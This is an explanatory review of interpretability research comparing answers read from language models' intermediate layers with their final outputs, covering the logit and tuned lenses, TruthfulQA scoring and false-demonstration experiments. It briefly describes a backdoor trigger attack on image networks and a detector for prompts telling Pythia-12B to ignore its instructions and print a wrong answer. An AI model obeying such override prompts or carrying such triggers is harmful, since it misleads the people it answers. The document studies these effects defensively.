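# Whether a language model's intermediate layers give more truthful answers than its final output

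## How an answer is read from an intermediate layer

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. It computes each prediction in a sequence of steps called layers, usually a few dozen, and the user sees only the last layer's result. Researchers with access to the model's internals can take the numbers an intermediate layer produces and convert them into an answer using the same rule the model applies at the end.

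That early answer is usually worse than the final one, but in some experiments it is right more often. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) conjectured that a model given a misleading prompt may know the right answer and still output the wrong one. Whether the experiments support this conjecture depends on how researchers decode and score the early answer and how they choose the layer.

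A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four of them for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026). Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer computes an update to that vector and adds it on. The update has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each position's vector separately. The running vector at a position is the residual stream. With h_ℓ for its value after layer ℓ, and with normalisation left out, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the step as

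h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + (attention output of layer ℓ) + (MLP output of layer ℓ)

So layers only ever add. A late layer can still undo an early one's contribution, by adding something that points the opposite way.

After the last layer, L, the model turns the vector at the final position of the prompt into a prediction:

logits = W_U · LayerNorm(h_L)

LayerNorm brings the vector to a standard scale. The unembedding matrix, W_U, then maps the vector to one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that sum to one. The answer this formula gives is the model's final output.

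### The logit lens

Since every layer adds to the same vector, h_ℓ has the same length as h_L, and the unembedding accepts either. The logit lens consists of making that substitution:

logits at layer ℓ = W_U · LayerNorm(h_ℓ)

The logit lens needs no training. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, describe it as running the model with all the updates after layer ℓ set to zero.

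In an invented example, the prompt is "The capital of Australia is", and at layer 20 the lens gives "Canberra" a logit of 7.1 and "Sydney" 6.8. At the last layer, the logits are 9.0 and 9.6. If only those two words are considered, the probability of "Canberra" falls from 57% to 35%. The model outputs "Sydney", though an answer read from layer 20 would have been scored as correct.

In a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues held with thirteen philosophy graduate students, one participant gave a model the pattern "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly, but the final layer produced "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

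The method dates from 2020, when a researcher who writes as nostalgebraist applied it to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The readouts "converge roughly monotonically to the final answer", as Belrose and colleagues summarise the finding. This means that each layer's readout tends to be closer to the model's final output than the previous layer's, whether that output is true or false. Belrose and colleagues also found, using their own improved lens, that each successive layer tends to predict ordinary text better than the last. An intermediate layer that beats the final output is therefore an exception to a general trend and needs explaining.

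The lens also gives only an approximation. Lincroft and colleagues warn that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highest at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token. The lens can also systematically favour some tokens, a bias that Belrose and colleagues reduce with a trained correction called the tuned lens. The calculation itself varies between papers. *CHAIR* (Sun, 2025) multiplies h_ℓ by the unembedding without the normalisation step, so "the answer at layer 20" may refer to different calculations in different papers.

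Engineers also read answers from intermediate layers, mostly to make models faster. If the answer at layer 20 is good enough, a system can return it and skip the remaining layers. This is called early exit. Many early-exit systems change the model's training or add trained classifiers to improve the intermediate answers. Halawi and colleagues treat the logit lens as a form of early exit that does neither, and they use it to study the model.

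A truth probe is a classifier that researchers train on labelled hidden states to tell true from false. Unlike a lens, it does not use the model's own output vocabulary. Halawi and colleagues give more weight to lens accuracy than to probe accuracy because a trained classifier can often find the right answer somewhere in a high-dimensional vector, whereas the lens finds it only along a direction from which the model later decodes. This is a good reason to prefer lens evidence, but it does not show that the model uses the information at that point. Barez and colleagues object that later layers may never use what a probe finds, and Lincroft and colleagues have much the same reservation about the lens.

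### TruthfulQA and its scores

Many comparisons between layers use *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a benchmark of 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. One question is what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. GPT-3, a large model OpenAI released in 2020, answered that you may develop arthritis. Lin and colleagues call this an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that the model produces because its training text makes it likely.

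Draft questions for TruthfulQA were tried on GPT-3, and those it consistently answered correctly were thrown out, which left 437. Another 380 were then written using that experience, but weren't tested. The benchmark therefore leans towards questions on which one model's final output failed. On such questions, almost any other way of getting an answer, including reading it from an intermediate layer, has room to look better. Some of that advantage may carry over to models that learned from similar text. TruthfulQA is thus reasonable for finding late layers that repeat misconceptions, but poorly suited to estimating how often they do so in general.

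The reference answers are also open to dispute. An outside validator disagreed with 7% of a sample of 100, and Lin and colleagues marked 6% of another person's answers as false, though they suspect that both people made some mistakes. They note that the differences between their models mostly exceed that range, but a gap of two or three points between layers would not.

The multiple-choice version gives each question a set of true and false reference answers. The model does not see them as a list. Instead, the experimenter appends each answer to the question and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

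s(a) = log p(a₁ | question) + log p(a₂ | question, a₁) + …

The same sum can be computed at any layer by replacing p with that layer's readout. Sun did this for every layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and plotted the results for three questions. Up to about the middle of the network, the scores hardly changed and depended mainly on the number of tokens in the answer. When a readout spreads its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary, every token incurs about the same penalty, so short answers rank higher whatever their content. For all three questions, a false answer ranked highest in these layers.

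Three scores summarise the result. Let P(a) be the probability that corresponds to s(a). For a single question,

MC1 = 1 if s(best true answer) > s(f) for every false answer f, and 0 otherwise

MC2 = (sum of P over the true answers) / (sum of P over all answers, true and false)

MC3 = (number of true answers t with s(t) > s(f) for every false f) / (number of true answers)

and the benchmark score is the average over questions. The definition of MC2 is the one that Lin and colleagues give for their multiple-choice task. For MC1, *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a later post by the benchmark's creators, confirms that the original code compared log-probabilities and took the highest, with one correct answer against four or five incorrect ones. MC3 here follows Sun, and *Truth-Aware Context Selection* (2024) words it in much the same way.

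Papers do not all describe MC2 and MC3 the same way. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) describes MC2 as the proportion of questions on which the true answers have a higher total probability than the false ones, and MC3 as the proportion on which every true answer ranks above every false one. Suppose a question has two true answers with probabilities 0.04 (the best answer) and 0.02, and two false ones with probabilities 0.03 and 0.01. The formulas above give an MC2 of 0.6 and an MC3 of 0.5, while that paper's descriptions give 1 and 0. MC1 is 1 either way. Published MC2 and MC3 figures are therefore safe to compare only within a paper or between papers that share code.

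In its original form, MC2 measures the true answers' share of the probability rather than accuracy. If that share is 0.30 at the last layer and 0.45 at layer 20, layer 20 scores 15 points higher, even though the false answers have most of the probability at both layers.

The creators now recommend a version with one true and one false option per question, because the common practice of showing a model all the options at once lets it do well by picking the odd one out. They found that models scored about the same in both formats, so they think the older results probably stand.

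### Three ways for an earlier layer to do better

Once an experimenter has read an answer from every layer and marked each one right or wrong, the claim that intermediate layers do better can refer to any of three quantities.

The fixed-layer gap is the accuracy at one layer, chosen in advance, minus the accuracy of the final output. Halawi and colleagues come close to measuring it by reading answers from layer 16 of GPT-J, an open six-billion-parameter model, for every dataset. When the prompt contained false examples, that layer was more accurate than the final output on all but one of their datasets.

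The best-layer gap is the accuracy of the highest-scoring layer minus the accuracy of the final output. If the search includes the last layer, the gap cannot be negative. Choosing the layer after seeing the scores also inflates the gap.

The per-question oracle counts a question as solved if any layer gets it right, and that layer can differ from question to question. *Shallow-Deep Networks* (Kaya, Hong and Dumitras, 2018) used this measure, under the name "cumulative accuracy", for image classifiers with internal classifiers added at several depths. In one network, VGG-16, the final classifier was right on 59% of images, while at least one classifier, internal or final, was right on 75%.

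The following table is invented. It has five questions and four layers, and layer 4 gives the final output.

| Question | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 (final) | Any layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | right | right | right | right |
| B | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| C | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |
| D | wrong | right | right | wrong | right |
| E | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right |
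| Accuracy | 20% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 100% |

The same twenty marks give three different gaps. An experimenter who chose layer 2 in advance would report a fixed-layer gap of zero. One who chose layer 3 after looking at the bottom row would report a best-layer gap of 20 points. The oracle gets every question right, scoring 60 points above the final output.

The 20-point gap is also a net figure. Between layer 3 and layer 4, the model's answers to questions B and D became wrong and its answer to E became right. The gap could therefore be zero even if the last layer had made some answers wrong, as long as it corrected the same number of others.

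The oracle can count lucky guesses as correct answers. On question C, only layer 1 is right, and layer 1 is right on one question in five, which is no better than guessing among four or five options. If four layers guessed independently among four options, each would be right 25% of the time, but at least one would be right on 68% of questions (1 − 0.75⁴). Luck contributes less than that in real layers, which are not independent because each starts from the previous layer's vector. But the oracle's score still rises with every added layer, and nobody can use the oracle to answer a question, because choosing the right layer requires already knowing the answer.

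## False examples in the prompt: where earlier layers do better

If a prompt contains several solved examples followed by an unsolved one, a language model will usually continue the pattern without any further training. Researchers call the solved examples demonstrations and the technique few-shot learning. Halawi and colleagues gave models demonstrations with false answers, then read the models' own answers from every layer. Their experiment is the clearest evidence so far that an intermediate layer can give more truthful answers than the final output.

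### The experiment

In the simplest task Halawi and colleagues used, a toy dataset called Unnatural, the model sorts objects into three categories. A correct prompt contains lines such as "onions: plant/vegetable" and "hockey: sport" and ends with "horse:", which the model should complete with "animal". In the permuted labels condition, the labels are consistently wrong. Every vegetable might be labeled "sport", every sport "animal", and every animal "plant/vegetable", so a model that follows the pattern will call the horse a plant. They also tried random labels, and prompts in which half the examples had correct labels and half had permuted ones.

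The main results cover 14 existing text-classification datasets, with tasks that include judging the sentiment of film reviews and financial news, detecting hate speech, recognising paraphrases and sorting articles by topic. For each model and dataset, the researchers sampled 1,000 prompts with up to 40 demonstrations, or up to 20 for GPT2-XL, which accepts only shorter prompts. They scored the answers by calibrated accuracy, which corrects for a model's constant preference for one label. The 11 models all date from 2023 or earlier. Eight were pretrained models with 410 million to 20 billion parameters, and three were versions of these further trained to follow instructions.

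False demonstrations lowered the accuracy of the final output. With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J scored 28 points lower with permuted labels than with correct ones, 15 points lower with random labels, and 12 points lower with half-correct labels. On most datasets, the drop in accuracy grew as the prompt got longer.

A model could lose accuracy this way because it copies the false pattern or because it gets confused and answers at random. To tell these apart, Halawi and colleagues looked at tasks with more than two labels and counted how often GPT-J chose the wrong label assigned by the permutation. It did so about twice as often with 40 demonstrations as with none, so it was largely copying.

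### Where the curves separate

The logit lens reads an answer from each layer, so accuracy can be measured layer by layer. In the early layers, accuracy is about the same whether the demonstrations are true or false. It then diverges sharply, tending to keep rising towards the last layer with correct labels but falling with permuted or random ones.

Halawi and colleagues locate the separation at the "critical layer", where the gap between the curves first reaches half its final size. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the curves separate between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. The critical layer is 9 in Pythia-6.9B and between 13 and 17 in Llama-2-7B. Within a model it hardly depends on the task, which suggests that the same part of the network is responsible for the separation in both film reviews and news stories. The size of the drop depends on how many of the labels are false. The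 curves for prompts with 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% false labels lie in order between the curves for prompts with none and prompts with only false labels.

The name for this pattern, overthinking, comes from *Shallow-Deep Networks*, which compares image classifiers to people who spend too long on an easy problem. The paper says a network overthinks an image if one of its internal classifiers gives the right label before the last layer. Often this only wastes computation, which happened on up to about 95% of images. But sometimes the network then changes the right label to a wrong one, and this accounted for up to about half of a network's errors.

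The two papers measure "overthinking" differently. *Shallow-Deep Networks* uses the correct answers to pick the best classifier for each input. The effect nearly vanishes when a single internal classifier is compared with the final one across all inputs. When the researchers added internal classifiers to four finished networks without retraining them, the best internal classifier beat the final one in only one network, by 59.3% to 58.6%. In another, it was almost six points worse. Halawi and colleagues compare accuracy over whole datasets, so their result is less likely to be due to luck.

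The image study contains one close parallel to false demonstrations. In a backdoor attack, an attacker tampers with a network's training so that a hidden trigger in an image produces a wrong label. Taking the network's answer from an earlier layer raised its accuracy on images with the trigger from 12% to 84%. In both cases, misleading input has much of its effect in the later layers.

### How large the gain is

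The table below gives the average calibrated accuracy, in percent, over the 14 datasets, with standard errors. "Late layers removed" is the logit lens reading at the last full layer. For the last two columns, Halawi and colleagues removed only the attention or only the MLPs from the later layers.

| Model and last full layer | Labels | Full model | Late layers removed | Late attention removed | Late MLPs removed |
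|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 16 | permuted | 37.4 ± 1.5 | 47.7 ± 1.5 | 47.6 ± 1.5 | 38.0 ± 1.5 |
| GPT2-XL, 30 | permuted | 42.0 ± 1.5 | 44.6 ± 1.5 | 46.1 ± 1.5 | 42.9 ± 1.5 |
| GPT-NeoX, 32 | permuted | 45.2 ± 1.5 | 46.1 ± 1.5 | 44.4 ± 1.5 | 44.8 ± 1.5 |
| GPT-J, 16 | correct | 65.5 ± 1.4 | 64.0 ± 1.4 | 64.5 ± 1.4 | 65.8 ± 1.4 |
| GPT2-XL, 30 | correct | 54.2 ± 1.5 | 53.7 ± 1.5 | 54.1 ± 1.5 | 52.5 ± 1.5 |
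| GPT-NeoX, 32 | correct | 61.7 ± 1.4 | 62.2 ± 1.4 | 60.9 ± 1.4 | 56.8 ± 1.3 |

Only GPT-J's gain is large compared with its standard error. If the two measurements are independent, the standard error of their difference is about 2 points. GPT-J gains 10.3 points, about five times that. GPT2-XL gains 2.7 and GPT-NeoX 0.9, which could easily be noise. If the researchers used the same prompts for both measurements, the standard errors are smaller, but GPT-NeoX's gain would still be slight.

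Even for GPT-J, the table shows that false demonstrations already lower accuracy at layer 16. The model scores 64.0% there with correct labels and 47.7% with permuted ones, a drop of 16 points. At the last layer the drop is 28 points, so stopping at layer 16 makes it a little over 40% smaller.

An early layer could outscore the final output without containing any information about the right answer. On a task with two labels, a model that followed permuted demonstrations perfectly would score 0%, so random guessing would beat it. Across the 14 datasets, which have between 2 and 14 labels each, guessing would score about 37% on average. GPT-J's final output is no better than that, at 37.4%. Its layer 16 scores about 11 points higher, so that layer does contain information about the right answer, though far less than when the demonstrations are correct.

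Stopping early makes little difference when the demonstrations are true. GPT-J loses 1.5 points, which is within the error, and the other two models change by about half a point. Halawi and colleagues report that stopping at the critical layer helps on most datasets when all the labels are correct. The averages in the table, which come from other layers, don't show this benefit.

For the full set of models, the paper counts the tasks on which one intermediate layer does better than the final output when the prompt contains false demonstrations. The 16 tasks are the 14 datasets, Unnatural, and a variant of a film-review dataset with the labels "A" and "B".

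| Model | Layer | Tasks on which it beats the final output |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 19 | 16 of 16 |
| GPT-J | 16 | 15 of 16 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 27 | 14 of 16 |
| GPT2-XL | 36 | 13 of 16 |
| GPT-J, instruction-tuned | 17 | 13 of 16 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 13 | 12 of 16 |
| GPT2-XL, instruction-tuned | 7 | 12 of 16 |
| Pythia-410M | 14 | 11 of 16 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 5 | 11 of 16 |
| Pythia-12B | 16 | 11 of 16 |
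| GPT-NeoX-20B, instruction-tuned | 32 | 11 of 16 |

The strongest result is for Llama-2-7B, where layer 19 beats the full model on all 14 real datasets and both toy tasks. If each real dataset were a coin toss, a layer would beat the full model on all 14 about once in 16,000 tries. Even picking the best of the model's 32 layers could not explain that, although the datasets are too similar to count as fully independent tosses. Halawi and colleagues use this model to argue that overthinking isn't caused by too little training, because its developer, Meta, followed newer guidance on how much text a model of a given size needs.

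The evidence at the bottom of the table is much weaker, since 16 coin tosses give eleven or more heads about one time in ten. The layer also varies from model to model, and for GPT2-XL and GPT-NeoX it isn't the one used in the table of averages, so some of these counts may come from layers chosen after seeing the curves. Halawi and colleagues conclude that neither model size nor instruction tuning seems to affect overthinking. The counts do favour early layers in every model, but they are little evidence of how the size of the gain varies.

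Prompt wording also matters. The researchers tried 15 prompt formats on SST-2, a dataset of film reviews. Accuracy under false demonstrations rose and then fell in ten formats, all of which use "positive" and "negative" or "good" and "bad" as labels. This pattern didn't appear in four others, which use "yes" and "no", "true" and "false", or ratings of 0 and 5 stars. The remaining format did badly even with correct labels. With "A" and "B" as labels, early layers were no better than chance. The early answer seems to depend on a label whose ordinary meaning describes the review.

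### False induction heads

The table of averages also suggests that late attention is the cause. In GPT-J, removing only the late attention helps almost as much as removing the late layers (47.6% against 47.7%), while removing only the late MLPs does almost nothing. This makes sense because the false labels are earlier in the prompt, and only attention can draw information from there. GPT-NeoX shows no comparable effect, so this evidence too comes mostly from GPT-J.

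Each layer's attention consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes its own weights over the earlier positions and copies information from them in proportion. Researchers already knew of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If "A B" has occurred earlier and "A" appears again, an induction head raises the probability of "B". Halawi and colleagues looked for heads that do something similar with categories rather than exact words.

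Suppose the prompt has labelled tomato, garlic and kale as "sport" and now ends with "beet:". A false induction head would work in three steps:

1. At the final position, it attends to the labels of earlier demonstrations rather than to other words.
2. Among those labels, it favours the ones that follow other vegetables.
3. It adds to the residual stream a vector that raises the logit of the label it found, "sport".

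The second step may explain why the effect appears late, because a head can match beet with garlic only after earlier layers have encoded both as vegetables.

The prefix-matching score measures the first two steps. For a given head,

PM = (attention to labels of same-class examples) − (attention to labels of other examples) / (number of labels − 1)

In an invented example with three categories, a head that puts 0.6 of its attention on the labels after vegetables and 0.1 in total on the other labels scores 0.6 − 0.1/2 = 0.55. A head that puts 0.2 on the labels of each category scores 0.2 − 0.4/2 = 0, because it doesn't distinguish between them. On Unnatural, these scores stay low in early layers and rise around the critical layers.

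That is only a correlation, so the researchers removed the five GPT-J heads with the highest scores on Unnatural, about 1% of the model's heads, by setting their outputs to zero. They ran the altered model on the 14 real datasets, which they hadn't used to select the heads. The accuracy gap between correct and permuted prompts shrank by 38.9% on average, and accuracy with correct labels fell by 1.3 points. Removing five heads at random barely helped with permuted labels.

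Removing the five chosen heads had a smaller effect with the other kinds of false prompt. It closed 15% of the gap for half-correct labels and 31% for random labels, while removing heads picked at random widened both gaps.

The reduction varied widely between datasets. With permuted labels, it was 15% on SICK, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, 32% on the news dataset AG News, and 95% on one other dataset. The overall figures are averages of these percentages, so a dataset where false labels did little harm counts as much as one where they did a lot. On one dataset with half-correct labels, removing random heads changed the gap by −218%, which is only plausible if the gap was tiny. The evidence that these heads matter is good, but the 38.9% average is less precise than it looks.

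To check the third step, Halawi and colleagues applied the logit lens to each head's output separately. On average, the five heads raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's. For 100 random sets of five heads, the average difference was −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.41. The lens rescales each head's output before converting it to logits, so the 6.5 is better evidence of which label the heads promote than of how much they contribute.

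Most of the gap remains after the five heads are removed. Halawi and colleagues suggest that they may have missed other components that copy false labels. On Unnatural, removing 15, 35 and then 75 heads helped progressively more. Removing a head sets its output to zero, and Halawi and colleagues note that zero may be an unusual value, in which case the removal itself does some damage. Replacing the output with its average value would avoid part of this problem.

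Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, used a gentler replacement and got a much cleaner result. They gave Google's 2024 model Gemma-2 9B sums with one added to every answer, as in 1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=?. With 16 examples in the prompt, the model followed the pattern on 86% of the test questions, giving answers such as 7. They then replaced the outputs of six attention heads, mostly in the later layers, with the outputs those heads produce when the prompt contains ordinary sums. The model now gave the ordinary answer every time. Doing the same to six random heads changed little.

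Ye and colleagues think the model first computes 6, and later heads then add the "+1" picked up from the demonstrations. They regard false demonstrations as another case of the same two-step process, in which the second step swaps labels instead of adding one. They found similar groups of heads in Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B. The six Gemma heads also mattered when the demonstrations shifted every answer to a multiple-choice question by one letter, which is very close to permuting labels.

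The same heads also help with useful tasks. Replacing their outputs sharply reduced Gemma's accuracy on a simple letter-shifting cipher and on addition in base 8, both of which the model had to learn from the prompt. Removing such heads to make a model more truthful could therefore make it worse at learning from correct examples.

### Replications and newer models

The logit lens works poorly on some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, so the original method could not be used on them. Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with their tuned lens on BLOOM 560M, GPT-Neo 1.3B and GPT-Neo 2.7B. On SICK, the dataset for which they show curves, accuracy with false demonstrations peaked at around 40–45% at an early layer in all three models and fell to chance (about 33%, since SICK has three labels) by the last layer.

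The tuned lens replication makes it less likely that overthinking is an artefact of the logit lens. The tuned lens is trained to reproduce the model's final output, without information about which labels are true, so it isn't trained to favour correct answers at intermediate layers. But the replication is not independent, because Halawi and Steinhardt also co-wrote the tuned lens paper. The three models are also small, and all date from 2022 or earlier.

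No published study appears to have repeated the full experiment on a model released in 2025 or 2026. The closest is *In-Context Fixation* (2026), which applies the logit lens to Llama-3.2-1B, a 16-layer model from 2024. It compares control prompts with prompts whose demonstrated labels lead the model away from the right answer. At layers 9 to 11, the lens gives the right answer close to 100% of the time with both kinds of prompt. By layer 14, accuracy has fallen to 0% with the misleading prompts and to 49% with the control prompts.

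The drop to 0% is steeper than any in Halawi and colleagues' averages. But accuracy also falls in the control condition, by half, so misleading labels can explain only part of the drop. The paper's causal claim therefore rests on a separate experiment that copies internal activations from one run into another. Layer 14 also has the largest effect of any single layer in that experiment. Pythia, an older model, shows a similar but more gradual change between layers 7 and 11.

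A correct early answer does not appear in every experiment with false demonstrations. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) studies prompts in which some demonstrations follow a correct rule and others a corrupted one. In early layers, the logit lens gives almost no probability to either rule's answer. Confidence rises abruptly in late layers, and when a single demonstration is corrupted, the correct and corrupted answers emerge together. The results possibly differ because a model can judge a film review without any demonstrations but may have to infer a rule from the prompt before it has an answer.

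## How the choice of lens changes the answer

In the experiment with corrupted rules, the logit lens assigned almost no probability to either answer in the early layers. The model may not have worked out an answer by then, or its vectors may have encoded one in a form that the unembedding can't decode. Other lenses help distinguish these cases. They agree with the logit lens at the end of the network but often differ from it in the middle layers, where most claims about more truthful layers come from.

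### Why the logit lens misreads intermediate layers

During training, the unembedding receives only the last layer's vector. Belrose and colleagues describe three ways an intermediate vector differs from the last layer's, each of which can make the readout misleading.

The updates that the logit lens leaves out may not average to zero. Suppose a model labels film reviews "good" or "bad", and the layers after layer 20 raise the logit of "bad" by 2 on every review. Layer 20 can then leave "bad" 2 points too low without harming the final output. The logit lens leaves out the later increase, so at layer 20 it favours "good" by 2 points too much on every review.

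Features also drift, so the model represents the same information along different directions at different layers. Belrose and colleagues compared the layers of Pythia-12B by their covariance matrices, which record how the numbers in each layer's vector vary together across many texts. The further apart two layers were, the less their matrices resembled each other. The last layer's matrix often differs sharply even from those just before it.

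A few dimensions of the vector also vary far more than the rest. In Pythia-12B, two of these "rogue dimensions" appear at layer 4 and dominate the covariance. LayerNorm divides by the spread of the whole vector, so a dimension that has extreme values at one layer but ordinary values at another changes the scale of all the other dimensions.

To measure the resulting bias, Belrose and colleagues compared average probabilities. Let p(v) be the probability that the final output gives to token v, averaged over a large sample of text, and let q_ℓ(v) be the same average for the logit lens at layer ℓ. The bias is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two:

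bias at layer ℓ = Σ_v p(v) · log₂(p(v) / q_ℓ(v))

A lens has zero bias if it gives each token the same average probability as the final output does, even if the two disagree about individual sentences. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias is around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. At 4 bits, the lens typically underrates the tokens that the final output favours by a factor of 16. For comparison, the final outputs of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B differ by only 0.0068 bits, a factor of less than 1.005, although Pythia-12B is 75 times larger.

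A bias this large makes it risky to interpret differences between layers as changes in the model's answer. In the film-review example, "bad" gains 2 points after layer 20 on every prompt, regardless of the review, so the gain can't be a response to anything in the review. But the bias figure covers the whole vocabulary, so it doesn't show how far the lens favours one label over another. A lens could score "good" and "bad" too low by the same amount and still rank them correctly.

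In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top token is often the input token. For the prompt "The capital of Australia is", that token would be "is". For GPT-Neo, nostalgebraist tried running the last layer on the intermediate vector before decoding it, which helped only partly. In an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues still found no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

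### Building the tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects these problems in steps. Belrose and colleagues first add a learned vector, b_ℓ, that stands in for whatever the skipped layers contribute on average:

logits at layer ℓ = W_U · LayerNorm(h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

In the film-review example, b_ℓ would restore the missing 2 points for "bad". A constant can't correct for drift, so they also multiply h_ℓ by a learned matrix, A_ℓ, which re-expresses the vector in the directions that the last layer uses:

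logits at layer ℓ = W_U · LayerNorm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The model's own weights, including W_U, stay fixed. Training starts from the logit lens, with A_ℓ as the identity matrix, and then adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimise

D_KL(final output ‖ tuned-lens readout)

averaged over positions in ordinary text. Here the KL divergence compares the two distributions at each position, not their overall averages. Training takes 250 steps and about 66 million tokens, which come from the model's own pretraining validation data where that is available.

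Training the lens to match the model's final output keeps it from favouring correct answers, but also shifts every layer's readout towards the final answer. If the late layers often replaced right answers with wrong ones in ordinary text, the lens would tend to learn the same replacement and hide the difference between the intermediate and final answers.

But ordinary text rarely contains forty film reviews with swapped labels, so on such a prompt the lens has to extrapolate from corrections that suited other text. Its readout is roughly an estimate of what the model would usually output from a similar vector. If the estimate is "good" and the model outputs "bad", the late layers have probably done something unusual. That fits the overthinking Belrose and colleagues found when they repeated the false-demonstration experiment. But the lens may have supplied part of the early answer itself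 by completing a computation the model had only begun.

Evidence is mixed on how well a tuned lens works on models or data it wasn't trained on. Belrose and colleagues trained one on LLaMA-13B and applied it to Vicuna-13B, a chat fine-tune of the same model. On a set of conversations, it matched Vicuna's final output about as well as a lens trained on Vicuna itself. A narrower training set gave worse results. *SimLens* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested a tuned lens trained on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. On the yes/no questions of BoolQ, the lens's best layer scored only 52.6%, compared with 84.9% for the paper's own method. On HeadQA, a set of healthcare exam questions, the difference was less than a point (42.9% against 43.6%).

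Belrose and colleagues also tested prompts that told Pythia-12B to ignore its instructions and print a wrong answer. A detector that used only the tuned lens's answer probabilities at each layer identified these prompts almost perfectly on five of nine tasks. The detector did worse on most tasks when it used the logit lens. The tuned lens therefore remains informative on some unusual prompts, although a detector can work even if the readouts are wrong, as long as they differ from those on normal prompts.

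### Whether the lens and the model use the same information

A trained lens might predict the final output from features that the model doesn't use. To check for this, Belrose and colleagues looked for the direction in an intermediate vector whose removal changed the tuned lens's readout most, then the next most influential direction at right angles to the first, and so on. They removed a direction by replacing the vector's component along it with that component's average value. They then removed each direction from the model's own vectors and ran the remaining layers.

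At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, the directions that most influenced the lens's output also tended to most influence the model's, with a rank correlation of 0.89. No tested direction strongly affected the lens but not the model.

In a second check, Belrose and colleagues tested whether changing the vector moves the lens's output and the model's output in the same way. If a change doubles the lens's probability for "dog", for example, the model's probability for "dog" should also rise. At each layer of Pythia-160M, they replaced the vector's components along the ten most influential directions with those from a different text. The lens and the model responded more similarly at later layers. At every layer, the tuned lens matched the model somewhat better than the logit lens did.

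These checks make it unlikely that the tuned lens merely exploits irrelevant correlations. But the results come from two small models and are averaged over many texts. A lens could pass both checks and still misrepresent how a model processes a prompt full of false examples.

### How large the difference is at each layer

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) applied both lenses to every layer of GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019. The test was ordinary next-word prediction on about 205,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. The table shows how often each lens's top token matched the next token in the text.

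| Layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| 4 | 5.9% | 12.6% |
| 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| 8 | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| 10 | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| 11 (final) | 39.0% | 39.0% |

From layer 0 to layer 8, the tuned lens scores roughly 6 to 8 points higher than the logit lens. The difference then shrinks to zero at the last layer, where both lenses give the final output. Layer 8 is 16 points less accurate than the final output with the logit lens and 9 points less accurate with the tuned lens. On average, then, the logit lens understates the accuracy of this model's intermediate layers. With either lens, no intermediate layer is more accurate than the last one.

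Balogh also found that 53% of tokens were not ranked first by the tuned lens at any depth. The lens was therefore right at some depth on the other 47%, 8 points more than at the last layer. So GPT-2 has a positive per-question oracle gap on ordinary text, even though every intermediate layer is less accurate overall than the final output.

Changing the lens can reverse a result. Belrose and colleagues tested whether the examples Pythia-12B learned later in training were also the ones whose predictions settled in later layers. On QQP, a dataset about whether two questions mean the same thing, the rank correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens. With the logit lens alone, examples learned later would appear to settle in earlier layers. The tuned lens gave the higher correlation on 8 of the 11 tasks.

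### SimLens

The logit and tuned lenses replace the remaining layers with something much simpler. SimLens, a method from Ma and colleagues that needs no training, keeps those layers and shortens their input. It runs the full prompt up to layer ℓ, then discards every vector except those at the start token and the last token of the prompt. These two vectors pass through the remaining layers as normal, and the unembedding decodes the answer at the last position.

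On LLaMA-7B and Vicuna-7B, SimLens averaged 68.4% accuracy at its best layers on ARC, BoolQ and HeadQA, while direct decoding of the same layers averaged 25.2%. The 43-point difference is a poor measure of how much information about the correct answers those layers contained. At layer 16 of LLaMA-7B, direct decoding scored 0.0% on BoolQ, where guessing between "yes" and "no" would score about 50%. Direct decoding can return any token in the vocabulary, so the most likely explanation is that its top token was usually neither "yes" nor "no".

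Ma and colleagues then tested three newer models from 2024, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and scored only the candidate answers. With each method at its own best layer, SimLens's accuracy ranged from 1.1 points below the logit lens's to 0.7 points above it. SimLens still reached good answers at earlier layers. On ARC, it was 14.8 points ahead at layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B and 39.6 points ahead at layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A different lens can thus make an answer appear much earlier or later while barely changing the best accuracy.

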